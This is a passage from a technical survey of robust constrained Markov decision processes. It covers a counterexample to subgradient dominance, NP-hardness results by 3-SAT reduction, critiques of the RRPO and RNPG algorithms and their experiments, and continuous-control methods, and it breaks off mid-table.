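$$\min_{\lambda\ge0}\ \max_{y}\ \big[\,y+\lambda M^\star(y)\,\big].$$

They could not prove that its value equals $p^\star$, and in the two-state example it does not. The largest margin, as a function of the level, lies below the straight line joining its values at $y=1.343$ and $y=2$. The best multiplier, about 3.39, gives these two levels the same value, which is a bound of 1.720. This is tighter than the ordinary Lagrangian's 1.727 but still above $p^\star=1.700$, so applying a multiplier to the margin reintroduces a duality gap.

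## How hard is it to find a near-optimal feasible policy?

Bisection turns an RCMDP into a series of feasibility checks, and primal-dual loops turn it into a series of Lagrangian maximisations, but both still need a search over policies. The convergence proofs for that search relied on subgradient dominance, a property that Kitamura and colleagues showed in 2026 does not hold in general. They also proved that, with enough constraints, no algorithm, gradient-based or not, can efficiently find a near-optimal stationary policy on every problem unless P = NP. They work with costs and budgets, so lower totals are better.

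### The property behind the convergence proofs

Let $J(\pi)$ be the worst-case cost of a policy over a set of models. If a single model is worst, $J$ has an ordinary gradient. Its entry for a state and action is the discounted time the policy spends in the state, times the cost that follows the action. If several models tie for worst, any weighted average of their gradients is a subgradient. Projected subgradient descent, which EpiRC-PGS uses in its inner loop, repeatedly takes a small step against some subgradient.

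Because $J$ is not convex in the policy, general optimisation theory guarantees only that the descent comes close to a stationary point, where some subgradient leaves no room for improvement. The room that remains is

$$G(\pi)=\min_{g\in\partial J(\pi)}\ \max_{\pi'}\ \sum_{s,a}\big(\pi(a\mid s)-\pi'(a\mid s)\big)\,g(s,a),$$

where $\partial J(\pi)$ is the set of subgradients. Subgradient dominance means that there is a constant $D$ with

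$$J(\pi)-J(\pi^\star)\ \le\ D\,G(\pi)\qquad\text{for every policy }\pi.$$

Under this property, a policy with $G(\pi)=0$ is optimal, and one with small $G(\pi)$ is nearly optimal. Descent then finds an $\varepsilon$-optimal policy in about $\varepsilon^{-4}$ steps.

For a single known model, the property holds with $D=1/((1-\gamma)\min_s\mu(s))$ if the process can start in any state. Wang, Ho and Petrik claimed in 2023 that it also holds for every closed and bounded set of transition models. The withdrawn guarantee for EpiRC-PGS relied on a similar claim that also allowed several cost functions.

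### A policy that small steps cannot leave

The counterexample has three states, two actions and two models with deterministic transitions. The cost is 1 for each visit to the state $s_+$ and 0 otherwise. Under the model $P_1$, the transitions are as follows.

| State | Action $a_1$ | Action $a_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| $s_1$ | stay | go to $s_+$ |
| $s_2$ | go to $s_1$ | stay |
| $s_+$ | go to $s_2$ | go to $s_2$ |

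The model $P_2$ is the same with $s_1$ and $s_2$ exchanged. The process starts in $s_1$ or $s_2$ with probability 0.45 each and in $s_+$ with probability 0.1. The discount factor is 0.9.

An agent that always chooses $a_1$ settles in $s_1$ under $P_1$ and never enters $s_+$ unless it starts there. Its cost is 0.1, the lowest any policy can achieve. An agent that always chooses $a_2$ settles in $s_2$, but passes through $s_+$ once on the way if it starts in $s_1$, so its cost is $0.1+0.45\times0.9=0.505$. By symmetry, both policies cost the same under $P_2$.

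Suppose an agent that always chooses $a_2$ shifts a little probability to $a_1$. Under $P_1$, doing so in $s_1$ helps slightly, because it postpones the visit to $s_+$. A delay of one step saves 0.09, and the agent is in $s_1$ only if it starts there, so the saving is 0.04 per unit of probability shifted. Choosing $a_1$ in $s_2$ is far worse, because the agent spends about nine discounted steps there and each departure sends it through $s_1$ to $s_+$ again. Under $P_2$, the roles of $s_1$ and $s_2$ are swapped.

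| More $a_1$ in | Change in cost, $P_1$ | Change in cost, $P_2$ | Change in worst-case cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| $s_1$ only | −0.04 | +7.33 | +7.33 |
| $s_2$ only | +7.33 | −0.04 | +7.33 |
| both | +7.29 | +7.29 | +7.29 |

Under each model, some small change to the policy lowers the cost, but the same change raises the cost sharply under the other model. Any small change from always choosing $a_2$ therefore raises the worst-case cost, so that policy is a strict local minimum.

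The numbers also show how dominance fails. With $P_1$ or $P_2$ alone, $G$ is 0.0405, a tenth of the 0.405 that the policy loses to the best one, so a constant of 10 is enough at this policy. But the equal average of the two gradients points uphill in both states, so $G$ is zero when the set contains both models. The loss is still 0.405, so no constant $D$ is large enough.

With a small step size $\eta$, a descent step using the gradient under $P_1$ raises the probability of $a_1$ in $s_1$ by about $0.02\eta$. That makes $P_2$ the worst model, so the next step undoes the change and raises the probability of $a_1$ in $s_2$ by about $0.02\eta$ instead. The policy alternates between these two changes forever. Kitamura and colleagues prove that no action probability moves more than $3\eta$ from its starting value, whichever subgradient the algorithm picks at a tie.

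The policy must change a lot to escape. If the agent chooses $a_1$ with the same probability in $s_1$ and $s_2$, the cost rises to almost four times its starting value before it falls as that probability changes.

| Probability of $a_1$ | 0 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.95 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case cost | 0.505 | 0.577 | 1.112 | 1.936 | 0.810 | 0.486 | 0.100 |

Li (2025), in *Computational Hardness of Static Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes*, had already found a trap of this kind in a three-stage problem, also with two models. Let $q$ be the probability of the second action at the first stage. If later actions are chosen optimally, the worst-case cost is $\min\{q,\,1-2q\}$. This cost is 0 at $q=0$, rises to $1/3$ and then falls to −1 at $q=1$, so a learner that starts at $q=0$ stays there.

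### The error in the 2023 proof

Wang, Ho and Petrik assume that costs are non-negative. Each entry of a subgradient is a visit frequency times a future cost, so it is non-negative too. Their proof bounds a policy's loss by a negative constant times the sum of these entries, and then bounds that product by a measure of stationarity. The product cannot be positive and the loss cannot be negative, so the first bound can hold only at policies that are already optimal. At the trapped policy above, the entries sum to about 9.1 under either model, so the proof would imply that a loss of 0.405 is no greater than a negative number.

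This mistake differs from the one in the EpiRC-PGS paper, which concerned averages of tied gradients. The counterexample shows that neither proof can be repaired in full generality.

### Why no other algorithm can do much better

A trap stops one method from one starting point, and restarts or larger steps might avoid it. Kitamura and colleagues limit what such remedies can achieve in general by a reduction from 3-SAT, a standard NP-hard problem. A 3-SAT formula has variables that are true or false and a list of clauses such as "$x_1$ or not $x_2$ or $x_3$". The problem is to decide whether some assignment of the variables satisfies every clause. The reduction turns a formula into a robust MDP:

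1. Each variable becomes a state with two actions, "true" and "false". A stationary policy must treat a variable the same way however the agent got there.
2. Each clause becomes a state with three actions, one for each of its three terms. Each action leads to the state of the variable in that term.
3. Each clause also gets its own transition model, which sends the agent from the start to that clause's state. At the variable's state, the action that makes the term true leads to a free state for ever. The other action leads to a state that costs 1 at every step.

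If some assignment satisfies the formula, a policy that plays this assignment and picks a true term in every clause has zero cost under every model. Otherwise, any policy defines an assignment in which a variable is true if the policy chooses "true" for it more than half the time. This assignment leaves some clause unsatisfied, so each of the clause's three terms fails with probability at least one half. The cost begins three steps after the start, so the policy's expected cost under that clause's model is at least $0.5\gamma^3/(1-\gamma)$.

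An algorithm that always finds an $\varepsilon$-optimal stationary policy, with $\varepsilon$ below this value, could therefore decide 3-SAT. At $\gamma=0.9$ the limit is 3.65, while costs can range from 0 to 10. Evaluating a given policy is easy because there are only as many models as clauses, so the difficulty lies entirely in searching for a policy. For general non-rectangular sets, even evaluation is NP-hard.

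### The version with constraints

The uncertainty set in that reduction is not rectangular, because the model that sends the agent to a clause also determines what happens at the variables. For RCMDPs, Kitamura and colleagues move the differences between models into the cost functions. The adversary then controls only the first step, where it chooses which clause the agent visits, so the set is sa-rectangular. Once the agent reaches a variable's state, it stays there forever and chooses "true" or "false" at every step.

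Each clause has its own cost function. At each variable in the clause, the cost per step is 1 for the setting that makes the variable's term false and $1/(2-\gamma)$ for the other setting. The clause's own state has a one-time cost of $1/(2-\gamma)$, and the cost is zero everywhere else. At $\gamma=0.9$, $1/(2-\gamma)$ is about 0.909.

Because of the charge at the matching clause's state, the total under each cost function is at least 9.09 from that state and at most 9 from any other clause's state. In the worst case for each cost function, the adversary therefore sends the agent to the matching clause, and the worst-case total depends only on how the policy handles that clause.

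The RCMDP has a constant objective and one constraint per clause, each with the budget $\gamma/((2-\gamma)(1-\gamma))$, or 8.18. A policy can meet every budget exactly when some assignment satisfies the formula. If none does, every stationary policy exceeds some budget by at least

$$\frac{\gamma^2}{2(2-\gamma)},$$

which is 0.37 at $\gamma=0.9$. Deciding whether an RCMDP with an sa-rectangular set is feasible is therefore NP-hard. So is minimising the largest of several worst-case costs to within any $\varepsilon$ below that value. Bisection has to solve the same kind of problem at every reward level, since the margin is the smallest of several worst-case surpluses.

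Several features that usually make such problems easier do not help here. Even if violations of up to 0.36 are allowed, satisfiable and unsatisfiable formulas can still be told apart, because an unsatisfiable formula forces a larger violation. Slater's condition does not help either. If every budget is raised by 0.3, a satisfiable formula gives a problem in which some policy meets every constraint with 0.3 to spare, while an unsatisfiable formula still gives an infeasible problem. An efficient algorithm that always found a feasible policy under Slater's condition could therefore decide 3-SAT, because its answer is easy to check. The problem also stays hard when the uncertainty set is convex, because the expected cost is linear in the first step's transition probabilities and the adversary gains nothing by mixing destinations.

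The tolerance matters more. At $\gamma=0.9$ its limit is 0.37, which is under 4% of the largest possible total, and at $\gamma=0.99$ its limit is 0.49 out of 100. The proof for rectangular sets therefore rules out only fairly accurate algorithms, whereas the proof for finite sets of models rules out errors of up to 36% of the range at $\gamma=0.9$. Both constructions start in a fixed state. Convergence proofs for descent require some chance of starting in every state, and the problems stay hard, for a smaller $\varepsilon$, when a small chance of this kind is added.

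### One constraint, memory and mixing

With a single constraint and a rectangular set, checking feasibility alone means solving an ordinary robust MDP to find the policy with the lowest worst-case cost, then comparing that cost with the budget. Dynamic programming can approximate the cost to any accuracy. For exact answers, Pérez proves that policy iteration takes polynomial time on sa-rectangular sets given by linear inequalities if the discount factor is fixed. An algorithm that stayed polynomial when the discount factor is part of the input would settle a long-standing open question about parity games, a class of two-player games on graphs. For s-rectangular sets given by linear inequalities, the best bound he proves for the exact threshold problem is PSPACE.

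One objective with one constraint lies between these cases, and the 3-SAT reduction does not cover it. The reduction needs as many constraints as the formula has clauses, and it is easy to check whether a formula with a fixed number of clauses is satisfiable. The reduction therefore gives no reason to think the problem is intractable for a robot with a single safety limit, but it does not provide an efficient algorithm either.

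Without rectangularity, exact optimisation is hard even with only two models. Li encodes the problem of splitting a list of whole numbers into two groups with equal sums. For each number, the policy's action determines which model's cost includes it, and an extra cost discourages randomising, which would divide the number between the models. The lowest achievable worst-case cost equals half the total exactly when an even split exists, so it can be NP-hard to decide whether any policy satisfies even one constraint, if the budget is half the total. But the numbers may be very large, and after the costs are rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, the difference between an even and a nearly even split can be tiny, so this result does not rule out good approximations.

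The 3-SAT reductions fail for policies with memory. An agent that remembers which clause it came through can choose whichever setting satisfies that clause, without treating the variable consistently across clauses. It therefore meets every budget in the RCMDP above, whether or not the formula is satisfiable. The proof applies only to stationary policies, since a problem that is infeasible for them can be trivial for an agent that remembers just the clause.

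Hardness results exist for policies with memory, but for uncertainty sets that are not rectangular. Grand-Clément reports that maximising the smaller of a policy's returns under two transition models is NP-hard, even over history-dependent policies. Mannor, Mebel and Xu (2012), in *Lightning Does Not Strike Twice*, state a similar theorem for an adversary who can change the nominal model in only a limited number of states. Kitamura and colleagues note that the proof of this theorem is not publicly available.

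Mixed policies are an intermediate case. Exact feasibility is still NP-hard, whether the adversary moves before or after the draw, because no policy can cost less than the budget in any constraint of the 3-SAT construction, so a mixture meets all the budgets only if every policy it draws does. The figure of 0.37 does not carry over, however. A stationary policy must fail some clause of an unsatisfiable formula at least half the time, but if the agent draws a random assignment at the start, each clause with three different variables fails with probability only $1/8$.

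In the same construction, the game-based method that produces mixtures also has to solve an NP-hard problem. It needs an exact best response in every round, which here means finding the assignment that minimises the total multiplier of the unsatisfied clauses.

### When descent does succeed

Kitamura and colleagues give two conditions, either of which restores subgradient dominance if the process can start in any state. The constant $D$ is then the same as for an ordinary MDP.

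One condition is that every policy has a unique worst transition model, although several cost functions may tie for worst. The tied gradients then all use the same visit frequencies, so their weighted average is the gradient for a single MDP with averaged costs, where descent works. This covers problems where only the costs are uncertain. It also covers convex MDPs, whose objective is a convex function of the occupancy measure under known transitions, and therefore CMDPs.

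The other condition is that every policy has a robust action-value function. The action value of a state and action is the expected cost of taking that action and following the policy afterwards. The condition requires one of the worst models for the policy to have the highest action values among them at every state and action. An action that improves on the policy under that model also improves on it under the other worst models, so their gradients share a descent direction. Sa-rectangular sets and factor sets both meet this condition, because the adversary can choose the worst transition at every state-action pair at once.

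A strong enough penalty on the adversary for departing from the nominal model makes the worst model unique, which satisfies both conditions, even for some non-rectangular sets. However, the penalty changes the problem, because the adversary can no longer choose freely from the whole uncertainty set.

The resulting bound on the number of steps is polynomial but very weak. It grows as $\varepsilon^{-4}(1-\gamma)^{-18}$, and the second factor alone is $10^{18}$ at $\gamma=0.9$. For an ordinary MDP, the dependence on accuracy is only $\varepsilon^{-1}$. No one yet knows whether the slower rate can be avoided.

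With constraints, both conditions usually fail, even if the set is sa-rectangular, because two surpluses can tie while having different worst models. This happens at the optimum of the two-state example, where moving is the worse action for the reward but the better one for the utility, so neither set of action values is highest everywhere. A penalty on the adversary would make the worst model unique for each total, but the two totals could still tie with different worst models.

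The warehouse robot is an exception because the same floor is worst for both totals. Li shows that requiring every policy to have a unique worst model is restrictive when the list of models is finite. The worst model cannot switch from one to another without a tie in between, so it must be the same for all policies. The problem is then an ordinary MDP, or a CMDP if there are constraints.

Neither condition is necessary. The two-state example violates both, yet descent on its margin still reaches the optimum. The main unresolved case is unconstrained robust MDPs with s-rectangular sets. Dynamic programming solves these efficiently when the sets are convex, but nobody has proved that descent does. Kitamura and colleagues conjecture that subgradient dominance holds there, and give an s-rectangular example that has the property but meets neither condition. For convex sets, Li suggests trying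 to prove this by shrinking each set slightly to one with a strictly curved boundary, which makes the worst model unique, and then letting the shrinkage go to zero. A proof would not help with RCMDPs in general. Every sa-rectangular set is also s-rectangular, so the 3-SAT construction already applies.

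## What do methods that switch between reward and constraints achieve?

Descent on the smallest surplus has no general guarantee, because it can get stuck at a bad policy when two surpluses tie. But in 2025, two groups published guarantees for similar algorithms that need neither multipliers nor bisection. Ma and colleagues proposed RRPO (Rectified Robust Policy Optimization), and Ganguly and colleagues proposed RNPG (Robust Natural Policy Gradient). Both improve one total at a time and use the constraints to choose which one.

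### Switching instead of weighting

The idea comes from CRPO, an algorithm for ordinary CMDPs that Xu, Liang and Lan published in 2021. If the current policy violates a constraint, CRPO takes a step that raises the violated utility. Otherwise it takes a step that raises the reward. RRPO does the same with worst-case values. Each step uses the natural policy gradient, which has the same multiplicative form as mirror descent:

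$$\pi_{t+1}(a\mid s)\ \propto\ \pi_t(a\mid s)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{\eta}{1-\gamma}\,Q_i(s,a)\Big).$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size, and $Q_i(s,a)$ is the worst-case total $i$ from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the policy afterwards.

In the two-state example, this rule finds the policy that no multiplier could single out. If the agent moves too rarely, it misses the threshold and a utility step makes it move more often. If it moves too often, a reward step makes it move less. With small steps, the policy stays near the optimum, $x=8/17$. There, moving has a reward value 0.319 lower than staying and a utility value 0.118 higher, so each reward step undoes about 2.7 utility steps, and the proportion of the two kinds of step plays the role of the multiplier.

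In larger problems, the steps that improve reward and the steps that reduce constraint violation can cancel each other at a bad policy, as in EpiRC-PGS. A convergence proof has to rule this out or allow for it.

### RRPO step by step

CRPO returns a policy drawn at random from its feasible rounds. Ma and colleagues wanted to keep the best one, so they treat the reward as one more constraint, as in the epigraph form. Its threshold $d_0$ is the reward of the last policy that RRPO recorded. Each round evaluates the current policy and then does one of three things:

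1. If every total, including the reward, is within a tolerance $\delta$ of its threshold, RRPO records the policy and sets $d_0$ to its reward.
2. If a utility falls short by more than $\delta$, RRPO takes a step that raises it.
3. If only the reward falls short of $d_0$ by more than $\delta$, RRPO takes a step that raises the reward.

As printed, the algorithm can get stuck immediately. Recording a policy doesn't change it, so the next round evaluates the same policy, which passes again. In the two-state example, a run that starts with the policy of always moving and a low $d_0$ would record that policy and never leave it. The convergence proof treats the rounds that record a policy as reward steps, so the intended rule is presumably to record the policy and then raise the reward, as CRPO would. With that change and $\delta=0.01$, RRPO settles at a utility of about 0.101 and a reward of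 1.725. This reward is above the true optimum of 1.700 because the policy uses the whole tolerance.

### The theorem and its missing term

For rewards between 0 and 1, Ma and colleagues bound the expected loss of reward by

$$\frac{2D}{\eta T}+\frac{2\eta L}{(1-\gamma)^2}+2\bar\epsilon+\frac{4\ell c}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

$T$ is the number of rounds, $D$ measures how far the first policy is from the optimal one, and $\bar\epsilon$ comes from errors in evaluating policies. $L$ bounds how fast values change with the policy, and $\ell$ bounds how fast visit frequencies change with the model. $c$ is the diameter of the uncertainty set, the largest total variation distance between the next-state distributions that two of its models give for the same state-action pair. The printed theorem omits $\eta$ from the first term, but the proof includes it.

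If the step size shrinks like $1/\sqrt T$, the first two terms shrink at the same rate, and accurate evaluation makes the third equally small. The fourth doesn't depend on $T$. The tolerance $\delta$ must exceed the sum of all four terms, so the returned policy may also miss each threshold by an amount that grows with $c$. The theorem assumes that every policy visits every state with some minimum frequency under its worst model, which random starting states ensure.

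The first version of the paper had no term in $c$. Its error came to light on OpenReview, a website for public peer review, and the corrected paper acknowledges comments there from Arnob Ghosh and Toshinori Kitamura. The mistake was in how the proof compared the current policy with the optimal one. The comparison adds up the advantages of the optimal policy's actions, meaning how much better each action is than the current policy's average. It weights each state by how often the optimal policy would visit it under the *current* policy's worst model. That model changes from round to round, but adding up the rounds requires fixed weights. The first version switched to fixed weights using a bound that fails when advantages are negative. The corrected proof instead accounts for the switch using the distance between the two sets of visit frequencies, which is at most $\ell c$.

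The hardness result that Kitamura and colleagues published in 2026 shows that a better proof could not have established the original claim. Without the last term, and with constants that grow only polynomially, RRPO could find a nearly feasible policy for their 3-SAT construction and so solve an NP-hard problem efficiently. The corrected theorem does not contradict the hardness result because the adversary in that construction can send the agent to entirely different states, which makes $c=1$. At $\gamma=0.9$, the last term is then at least 360, while totals cannot exceed 10.

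### What the bound is worth for a large set

Ma and colleagues describe RRPO as converging to a neighbourhood of the optimum, but for most uncertainty sets that neighbourhood contains every policy. In the two-state example, where $c$ is 0.5, the last term is at least 2.6 even with the smallest $\ell$ that fits, while the total reward is at most 2. The theorem also requires $\delta$ to be above 2.6, but the utility threshold is $1/9$, so RRPO would accept a policy that always stays and collects no utility.

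For a bound that covers all problems with discount factor $\gamma$, $\ell$ must be as large as $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$. The last term is then $4\gamma c/(1-\gamma)^3$, or $3{,}600\,c$ at $\gamma=0.9$. Totals range from 0 to 10, so the bound is informative only if $c$ is below about 0.003.

Ignoring the uncertainty comes with a better guarantee than this. For any policy and any two models in the set,

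$$\big|V_i(\pi,P)-V_i(\pi,P')\big|\ \le\ \frac{\gamma c}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

Suppose an engineer solves the ordinary CMDP for the nominal model. The best robust policy is feasible for that problem, so the nominal optimum earns at least $p^\star$ under the nominal model. In the worst case it loses at most $\gamma c/(1-\gamma)^2$ of reward and misses each threshold by at most the same amount. At $\gamma=0.9$ this is $90\,c$, a fortieth of RRPO's term. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that an algorithm that learns only from the nominal model should also have an error proportional to $c$. Their theorem therefore gives no reason to prefer RRPO to plain CRPO, and the case for RRPO has to come from experiments. It may still be the better algorithm, since an upper bound doesn't show that the loss occurs, and the repaired version does well in the two-state example.

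### Gridworld and mountain car

Ma and colleagues compared RRPO with the original, non-robust CRPO on two small tasks, with a discount factor of 0.99 and three random seeds. The uncertainty sets contained every model whose next-state probabilities were within a fixed Euclidean distance of the nominal ones.

The first task is a 4 by 6 grid where the agent can reach the target by a short path beside dangerous blocks or by a longer, safer one. The agent earns 1 for reaching the target, loses 1 for hitting a block, and loses 0.1 for any other move. Hitting a block or trying to leave the grid also counts as 1 towards a safety limit of 0.2. Moves always succeed in training, but in the test the agent slips with probability 0.2. After a million training steps, RRPO had learned the longer path and CRPO the shorter one.

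In the second task, mountain car, an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. It loses 1 unit of reward per step until it reaches the goal, and each step above a speed of 0.06 counts towards a constraint budget of 4. The test raises gravity from 0.0025 to 0.003. Both algorithms learned feasible policies for normal gravity, and under the stronger gravity RRPO's policy had a much lower constraint cost.

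The results appear as learning curves, without a table of final values. One would hope for similar results from any robust method, and because the baseline is non-robust, the comparison provides little evidence about the switching rule itself. The researchers also picked the radius of the mountain-car uncertainty set, 0.0002, by hand from five candidates rather than deriving it from the change in gravity. They chose it after finding that larger values made the car too cautious and smaller ones made RRPO behave like CRPO. An engineer who doesn't know how the real system will differ can't tune the radius this way.

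### RNPG: the larger of two terms

Ganguly and colleagues make the switching rule part of the objective. They use costs and budgets. With $J_0$ for the worst-case objective cost, $J_i$ for the worst-case constraint costs and $b_i$ for the budgets, RNPG solves

$$\min_\pi\ \max\Big\{\frac{J_0(\pi)}{C},\ \max_i\big(J_i(\pi)-b_i+\xi\big)\Big\}.$$

$C$ is a fixed scaling constant (the paper writes $\lambda$, but it is not a Lagrange multiplier), and $\xi$ is a safety margin. In each round, RNPG finds the larger term and takes a natural-gradient step to reduce it. It finally returns the policy whose larger term is smallest. RNPG runs this search once, while EpiRC-PGS repeats a search of this kind at every reward level.

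A large $C$ makes the objective term small, so RNPG reduces the constraint costs unless the constraints already hold with nearly the full margin. Ganguly and colleagues set $C=2/(\xi(1-\gamma))$ for margins $\xi$ up to 1. Since $J_0$ is at most $1/(1-\gamma)$, the first term is then at most $\xi/2$. Any policy that stays below every budget by $\xi$ has a maximum of at most $\xi/2$, so the best policy for this problem must stay below every budget by at least $\xi/2$. That leaves room for the error of an approximate solution, so the returned policy can be strictly feasible. However, a large $C$ requires a more accurate solution, because RNPG must solve the scaled problem to within $\epsilon/C$ to get the objective cost right to within $\epsilon$.

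Their main theorem guarantees a policy that violates no constraint and is within $\epsilon$ of the optimum after a number of rounds of order $\xi^{-2}\epsilon^{-2}$. The theorem also states a factor of $(1-\gamma)^{-2}$, but their lemma gives $(1-\gamma)^{-4}$, which means a hundred times as many rounds at $\gamma=0.9$. A second theorem drops the margin, sets $C=2/(\epsilon(1-\gamma))$ and allows violations of up to $\epsilon$, but needs about $\epsilon^{-4}$ rounds.

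### An optimal policy with room to spare

The main theorem assumes that the *optimal* policy stays below every budget by a known amount $\xi$. Slater's condition is much weaker because it requires this only of some policy. If the optimal policy has slack in every constraint, small changes keep it feasible, so no small change can lower its objective cost. Kitamura and colleagues proved that for a single worst-case cost over an sa-rectangular set, every local optimum is global if the process can start in any state. The policy must then be optimal even without the constraints. So under this assumption the constraints do not raise the optimal objective cost, although they may still determine which of several equally good policies is acceptable.

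In most constrained problems of interest, the optimal policy meets its threshold exactly, as it does for the warehouse robot and the two-state agent. On the two-state example with $\xi=0.05$, and so $C=80$, RNPG's best policy moves 68% of the time. Its worst-case utility is 0.156, above the threshold of 0.111, but its reward is 1.595 instead of 1.700, and running more rounds does not close this gap.

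The argument for the objective cost does carry over to a weaker but still reasonable guarantee, that the returned policy is feasible and within $\epsilon$ of the best policy with slack $\xi$. A smaller margin $\xi$ brings this guarantee closer to the true optimum but requires more rounds.

### Two more assumptions

Even the weaker claim, like the second theorem, depends on two further assumptions. One is that some $\beta<1$ satisfies

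$$\gamma\,P(s'\mid s,a)\ \le\ \beta\,P_0(s'\mid s,a)$$

for every model $P$ in the set, where $P_0$ is the nominal model. Ganguly and colleagues explain this as a requirement that the adversary use only transitions that are possible in the nominal model. It is much stricter than that, because no transition may be as much as $1/\gamma$ times as likely as in the nominal model. At $\gamma=0.9$, the adversary can raise a probability by less than 11%, and at $\gamma=0.99$ by about 1%. The warehouse robot's set already breaks the limit, because it raises the chance of a collision from 0.20 to 0.25.

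The other assumption is that one policy solves the RNPG problem from every starting state. An unconstrained robust MDP with a rectangular uncertainty set always has a policy that is optimal from every state. With constraints this usually fails, because the starting state affects how much slack the constraint leaves. In the two-state example, an agent that starts in $s_1$ immediately collects a unit of utility and has no reason to move again, but an agent that starts in $s_0$ has a reason to move.

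The proof needs a stronger condition than this assumption provides. It requires that, from every state, the optimal policy incur no more of the currently largest cost than the current policy does. The assumption concerns only the largest term at each state, which may be a different cost. Suppose an agent starts in room A or room B with equal probability and stays there. At each step, one action adds to the first constraint cost and the other adds to the second, and the two costs have equal budgets. Choosing between the actions by a fair coin toss is best from both rooms, so the assumption holds. Now take a policy that always chooses the first action in A and chooses it 20% of the time in B. The first cost is larger overall, at 60% of steps, but in B it is only 20%, below the coin toss's 50%, so the inequality in the proof is false there. The printed argument therefore doesn't establish the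 theorem even under its own assumptions, although this example doesn't refute the theorem.

These two assumptions also separate the theorem from the hardness result, because the 3-SAT construction violates both. Its adversary can make one clause certain, far beyond the limit on transition probabilities, and no policy is best from every state. If a variable has to be true for one clause and false for another, an agent that starts at that variable does best by tossing a coin, while an agent that starts at the beginning has to commit to a value. Assuming only slack at the optimum would not rule out the construction, because it stays hard with slack in every budget, and its constant objective makes any policy with that slack optimal. Ghosh is an author of both papers, but the hardness paper doesn't discuss RNPG.

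### RNPG against EpiRC-PGS

Ganguly and colleagues tested RNPG on four small problems: swimming against a river current, a randomly generated MDP with 15 states and 20 actions, a frozen-lake grid, and a garbage-collecting robot in a city whose blocked streets keep changing. They report the following run times in seconds. RNPG used a discount factor of 0.99, so the fairest comparison is with the EpiRC-PGS column at 0.99.

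| Task | RNPG | EpiRC-PGS, 0.9 | EpiRC-PGS, 0.99 | EpiRC-PGS, 0.995 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| River swimming | 48.6 | 190.5 | 228.7 | 290.2 |
| Random MDP | 78.4 | 290.2 | 316.2 | 453.1 |
| Frozen lake | 160.3 | 453.7 | 561.5 | 620.1 |
| Garbage collection | 177.1 | 344.9 | 400.1 | 489.5 |

RNPG was between 2.3 and 4.7 times as fast as EpiRC-PGS at the same discount factor. The paper attributes this to the absence of a binary search. But EpiRC-PGS made 1,000 updates, 100 at each of 10 levels, and the other methods also made 1,000, so the search did not add any policy updates. RNPG must have taken less time per update, and the experiment doesn't isolate the cause. The times also don't measure how long either method needs to reach a given accuracy.

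The paper also lists the reward and constraint total of the best policy from each method, here at a discount factor of 0.99.

| Task | Requirement | RNPG: reward, constraint total | EpiRC-PGS: reward, constraint total |
|---|---|---|---|
| River swimming | at most 42.5 | 102.1, 42.2 | 121.2, 48.1 |
| Random MDP | at least 90 | 208.1, 98.7 | 100.6, 108.3 |
| Frozen lake | at most 52.5 | 109.2, 39.2 | 60.3, 57.7 |
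| Garbage collection | at most 52.5 | 172.2, 22.1 | 142.5, 55.6 |

RNPG meets all four requirements and usually earns more, while EpiRC-PGS meets only one. However, some of these numbers cannot be correct as labeled. No step in the river-swimming task pays more than 1, so a total discounted at 0.99 cannot exceed 100, yet the totals reported for both methods do. RNPG's rewards on the last two tasks have the same problem. The requirements also vary within the paper. Its list of settings gives a river-swimming limit of 42, which RNPG's 42.2 would violate, and limits of 55 and 60 for the last two tasks.

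The experiments don't test the theorem either. They used $C=50$ and no margin, but the theorem requires $C$ to be at least 200 at this discount factor. They also replaced the fixed KL radius with a penalty on the adversary. In the river task, this penalty is so weak that one extra unit of expected future cost multiplies a next state's probability relative to the alternatives by about 22,000, whereas the theorem's conditions limit the increase to about 1%. The theorem's assumptions therefore can't explain any good results RNPG gets in these experiments.

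## How well do these methods work in continuous control?

Most of the guarantees in the previous sections concern problems with finitely many states, where an algorithm can store a value for every state and compute the worst case exactly. A robot's joint angles and speeds vary continuously, so its controller is usually a neural network (the actor) that turns a measured state into an action. A second network (the critic) estimates the total future reward or cost. Engineers train both on samples from a physics simulator.

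### What stands in for the worst case

A simulator returns a next state rather than a list of probabilities, so an algorithm can't use the one-step formulas for contamination or total variation sets and needs a substitute that takes less computation. Some methods take the worst result from a few altered simulators or train an adversary by gradient descent. Others give extra weight to bad outcomes or add a penalty to the cost.

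The tabular theorems don't carry over to any of these. They assume nearly exact worst-case values, but a critic's estimates can be far off in states that are rare in its training data. They also assume the policy can be changed in each state separately, whereas changing a network's weights affects its actions in many states at once. Some of their bounds, including RNPG's, grow with the number of states and are infinite when the state space is continuous. Paternain and colleagues showed that neural-network policies lose little in a CMDP, but only for a known model.

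### The DeepMind experiments of 2020

Mankowitz and colleagues trained their agents on three versions of each task: the nominal simulator and two altered ones, for example with pole masses of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5. The agent acts only in the nominal simulator. At every step, the altered simulators also receive the current state and action, and each returns its own next state $s'_j$. The reward critic learns from the worst of these next states for reward, and the cost critic from the worst for cost:

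$$y_r=r+\gamma\min_j Q_r\big(s'_j,\pi(s'_j)\big),\qquad y_c=c+\gamma\max_j Q_c\big(s'_j,\pi(s'_j)\big).$$

Here $y_r$ and $y_c$ are the training targets for the two critics, $Q_r$ and $Q_c$. The policy update then increases the reward estimate minus the multiplier times the cost estimate.

Mankowitz and colleagues prove that in the tabular case this evaluation converges for a fixed policy and multiplier, but the proof doesn't cover the quality of the final policy. The minimum over simulators also differs from a true worst case in two ways. The adversary can switch simulators at every step, so it can use a pole whose mass keeps changing, which is more pessimistic than any fixed mass. But each altered simulator runs for only one step from states that the agent reached in the nominal one, so the critics may never be trained on the states that a heavy pole would reach after several steps.

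The tests used six tasks from the Real-World Reinforcement Learning suite. In three of them a cart swings up a pole, with changes to the pole's mass or to the damping of the slider or joint. A two-legged walker had altered thighs or torso, and a four-legged robot had altered shins. The constraints limited how often joints moved too fast or too far, or how fast the pole moved near balance. The main score is the penalised return,

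$$R-1000\,\max\{0,\ J_C-\beta\},$$

where $R$ is the return, at most 1,000 per episode, $J_C$ is the average cost per step and $\beta$ is its budget. The difference $J_C-\beta$, when positive, is the overshoot. An overshoot of 0.1 therefore costs 100 points.

Each variant started from either D4PG or DMPO, which were among the best algorithms for continuous control at the time. The table shows averages over all six tasks and all test settings.

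| Training used the worst case for | D4PG: return | Overshoot | Penalised | DMPO: return | Overshoot | Penalised |
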